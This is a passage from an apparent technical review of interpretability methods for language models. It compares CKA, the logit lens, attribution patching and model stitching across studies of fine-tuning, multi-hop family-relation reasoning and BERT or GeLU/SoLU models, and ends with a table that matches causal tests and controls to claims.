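In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared all three kinds of evidence layer by layer. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, with two datasets per task.

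They used CKA to compare each layer before and after fine-tuning, and the logit lens to test how well each layer's states yielded the correct output. To estimate causal importance, they used edge attribution patching, which scores every connection from a component $u$ to a later component $v$:

$$S_{u \to v} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_x \left\langle \nabla_{a_v} \mathcal{L}(x),\; \Delta a_v \right\rangle \right|.$$

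Here $\Delta a_v$ is the change in the input to $v$ when $u$ receives a corrupted prompt, such as one with the sentiment words masked. The gradient measures how strongly $\mathcal{L}$, the model's preference for the correct output, responds to that input. Their product estimates the effect of patching a connection without a separate run for each one.

CKA changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where it fell to between 0.7 and 0.9. The logit lens results also improved mainly in later layers. The most important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones where attention patterns had changed most. The researchers describe the relation between change and importance as weak but report no correlation coefficient between CKA and the importance scores.

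The estimates were checked by patching the 400 highest-scoring connections, which lowered performance by 79 to 86 percent. Patching 400 random connections lowered it by 44 to 67 percent, so the highest-scoring connections mattered more than random ones, but many others mattered too.

A layer can be essential to a task without changing during fine-tuning, so the mismatch does not show that CKA located the changes wrongly. The importance scores belong to individual connections, whereas CKA compares states that include the effects of all earlier blocks. If fine-tuning changes only block 3 of a 12-block model, every later state contains that change and the later blocks' responses to it, so CKA with the original model may be lowest at layer 12.

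To find out which blocks produce the new behaviour, researchers could move the fine-tuned blocks into the original model one at a time or in groups. They could then compare the drop in CKA with how much of the new behaviour each transfer produces.

### Longer chains of family relations

Another way to test whether a readout follows the model's computation is to make the task harder in controlled steps. Curth and colleagues used short stories about families. In a two-hop story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The model must identify Elizabeth as Michael's daughter. The main tests used stories of 2 to 10 hops. The answer is always a single token, so the model has to compute it in one pass through its layers.

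They applied the logit lens to the final token and compared the results with patching. For patching, they changed one family relation in the story so that the model's prediction changed, then restored the original vector at one token and one layer. If $\ell$ is the difference between the logits of the original and new predictions, the recovery score is

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{changed}}}{\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{changed}}},$$

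with negative values set to zero. Restoring the changed word works in early layers, before later tokens have read it. Restoring the final token works only after the information has arrived there. Between these depths, neither vector alone determines the prediction.

The researchers tested both pretrained models from several families and fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and Pythia. Some of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which learns small additions to selected weights, in this case only those in the attention modules.

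| Models | Logit lens | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Some larger models reach plausible answers earlier on easier stories | Information generally leaves the changed word earlier in longer stories |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Answers appear at similar depths for all story lengths | Longer stories use more layers to combine information |
| Full fine-tuning | Answers to harder stories appear later, especially in larger models | Longer stories use more layers, and the models use more of their depth overall |

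Patching shows that the LoRA models start combining information earlier and finish later when the chain is longer. The logit lens alone would suggest that difficulty has no effect on how these models use their layers, because it records only the depth at which the final token's vector yields the answer. LoRA left that depth largely unchanged.

Curth and colleagues also measured the cosine between each block's update and the stream it is added to. In almost all the fine-tuned models, including those trained with LoRA, this cosine was markedly lower for longer stories. They interpret this as more new computation, which agrees with the patching results. Here, a simple geometric measure showed a difference that the logit lens did not show. The cosine results for pretrained models were mixed, however, and the researchers consider such measures harder to interpret than the lens or patching.

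The lens can also decode an answer that the model then does not output. In Phi-4-Reasoning, it decoded the correct answer for up to half of the ten-hop stories at intermediate layers, but for only 10 percent at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in. The researchers suspect that the prompts did not match the format the model had learned.

Patching can also be misleading. In the fine-tuned models, changing "uncle" back to "brother" at a single position often failed to restore the prediction, while the reverse change worked much better. The models attended more to the harder relation, so information about the uncle had already spread to other tokens. A failed patch at one position therefore does not rule out that the model used the information there earlier.

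### Stitching models together

Stitching extends causal tests to pairs of models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) used stitching alongside debiased CKA.

One experiment used copies of BERT that performed equally well on MNLI but differed widely on the trap sentences in HANS. The researchers selected the ten best and ten worst models on sentences with overlapping words. Because the copies all came from the same pretrained model, the researchers could join the lower layers of one to the upper layers of another without a learned map between them.

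Joins in the first three quarters of the network barely lowered accuracy on MNLI. In later layers, joins between a good and a bad model lowered accuracy significantly, while joins within either group still barely lowered it. CKA also separated the two groups only in these later layers. The paper's plot of distances shows that the groups were less similar to each other, although its text describes CKA between them as higher.

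Here CKA and an intervention clearly agree, and both methods used only ordinary MNLI sentences. But in the benchmark by Ding and colleagues, CKA predicted HANS accuracy poorly in the last layers. Comparing only the best and worst models is an easier test than ranking all hundred. The rows also differed, because Brown and colleagues used every token of inputs padded to 512 tokens. MNLI sentences are usually much shorter, so many of the rows were probably padding.

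A second experiment used a learned linear map to join small language models with different activation functions. One was GeLU, a common choice, and the other was SoLU, which was designed to make individual units easier to interpret. Feeding SoLU activations into the upper layers of a GeLU model gave a higher loss than the reverse. CKA could not have shown this difference because it gives one score for both directions.

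Brown and colleagues suggest that the GeLU models' representations may contain more useful information. But the upper layers may account for some of the asymmetry. When they stitched identical models together, the SoLU pairs also had a smaller penalty than the GeLU pairs, so SoLU layers may be easier to stitch to. Both mixed pairs did worse than the GeLU pairs, which suggests a real mismatch between the two types but does not explain why one direction was worse.

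Pythia 2.8B was also an outlier under CKA. Its middle layers were unlike those of the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models, although benchmark performance improves steadily with size across the Pythia family. Brown and colleagues point to its unusually small attention heads as a possible cause. They did not stitch these models, so it is unclear whether the low CKA scores reflect a difference in function or only in geometry.

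### Matching the test to the claim

Each intervention supports a particular kind of claim about layers, and each needs its own control.

| Claim | Causal test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do without a block | Skip the block, as Phang and colleagues did | Measure difficult inputs and other tasks separately |
| A vector carries a variable that affects the output | Replace it with the vector from an input that differs only in that variable | Use an input that differs only in a nuisance variable |
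| Information moves between two tokens over certain layers | Patch both tokens at every layer | Patch several positions together in case the information has spread |
| One token reads a particular variable from another | Patch only the keys and values on that route | Change each input variable separately |
| One model's upper layers can use another's representation | Stitch the models with the simplest map that works | Stitch each model to itself |
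| A fine-tuned block produces a new behaviour | Move it into the original model | Move other blocks, alone and in groups |

The Dyck-2 experiment proposed earlier makes such a test easy to set up. A researcher takes two prefixes that have the same filler and final pair but opening brackets in opposite orders. After each block, they replace the last token's residual stream in one run with the last token's stream from the other.

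In the worked example, the two vectors are identical until a block adds the answer, so replacing one with the other before that has no effect. Replacing it after the block should make the model switch to the other closing bracket, even though CKA between the layers before and after the block is 0.994. If the model switches only some of the time, a later head may be attending to the opening brackets again. Blocking that attention and repeating the replacement would test this.
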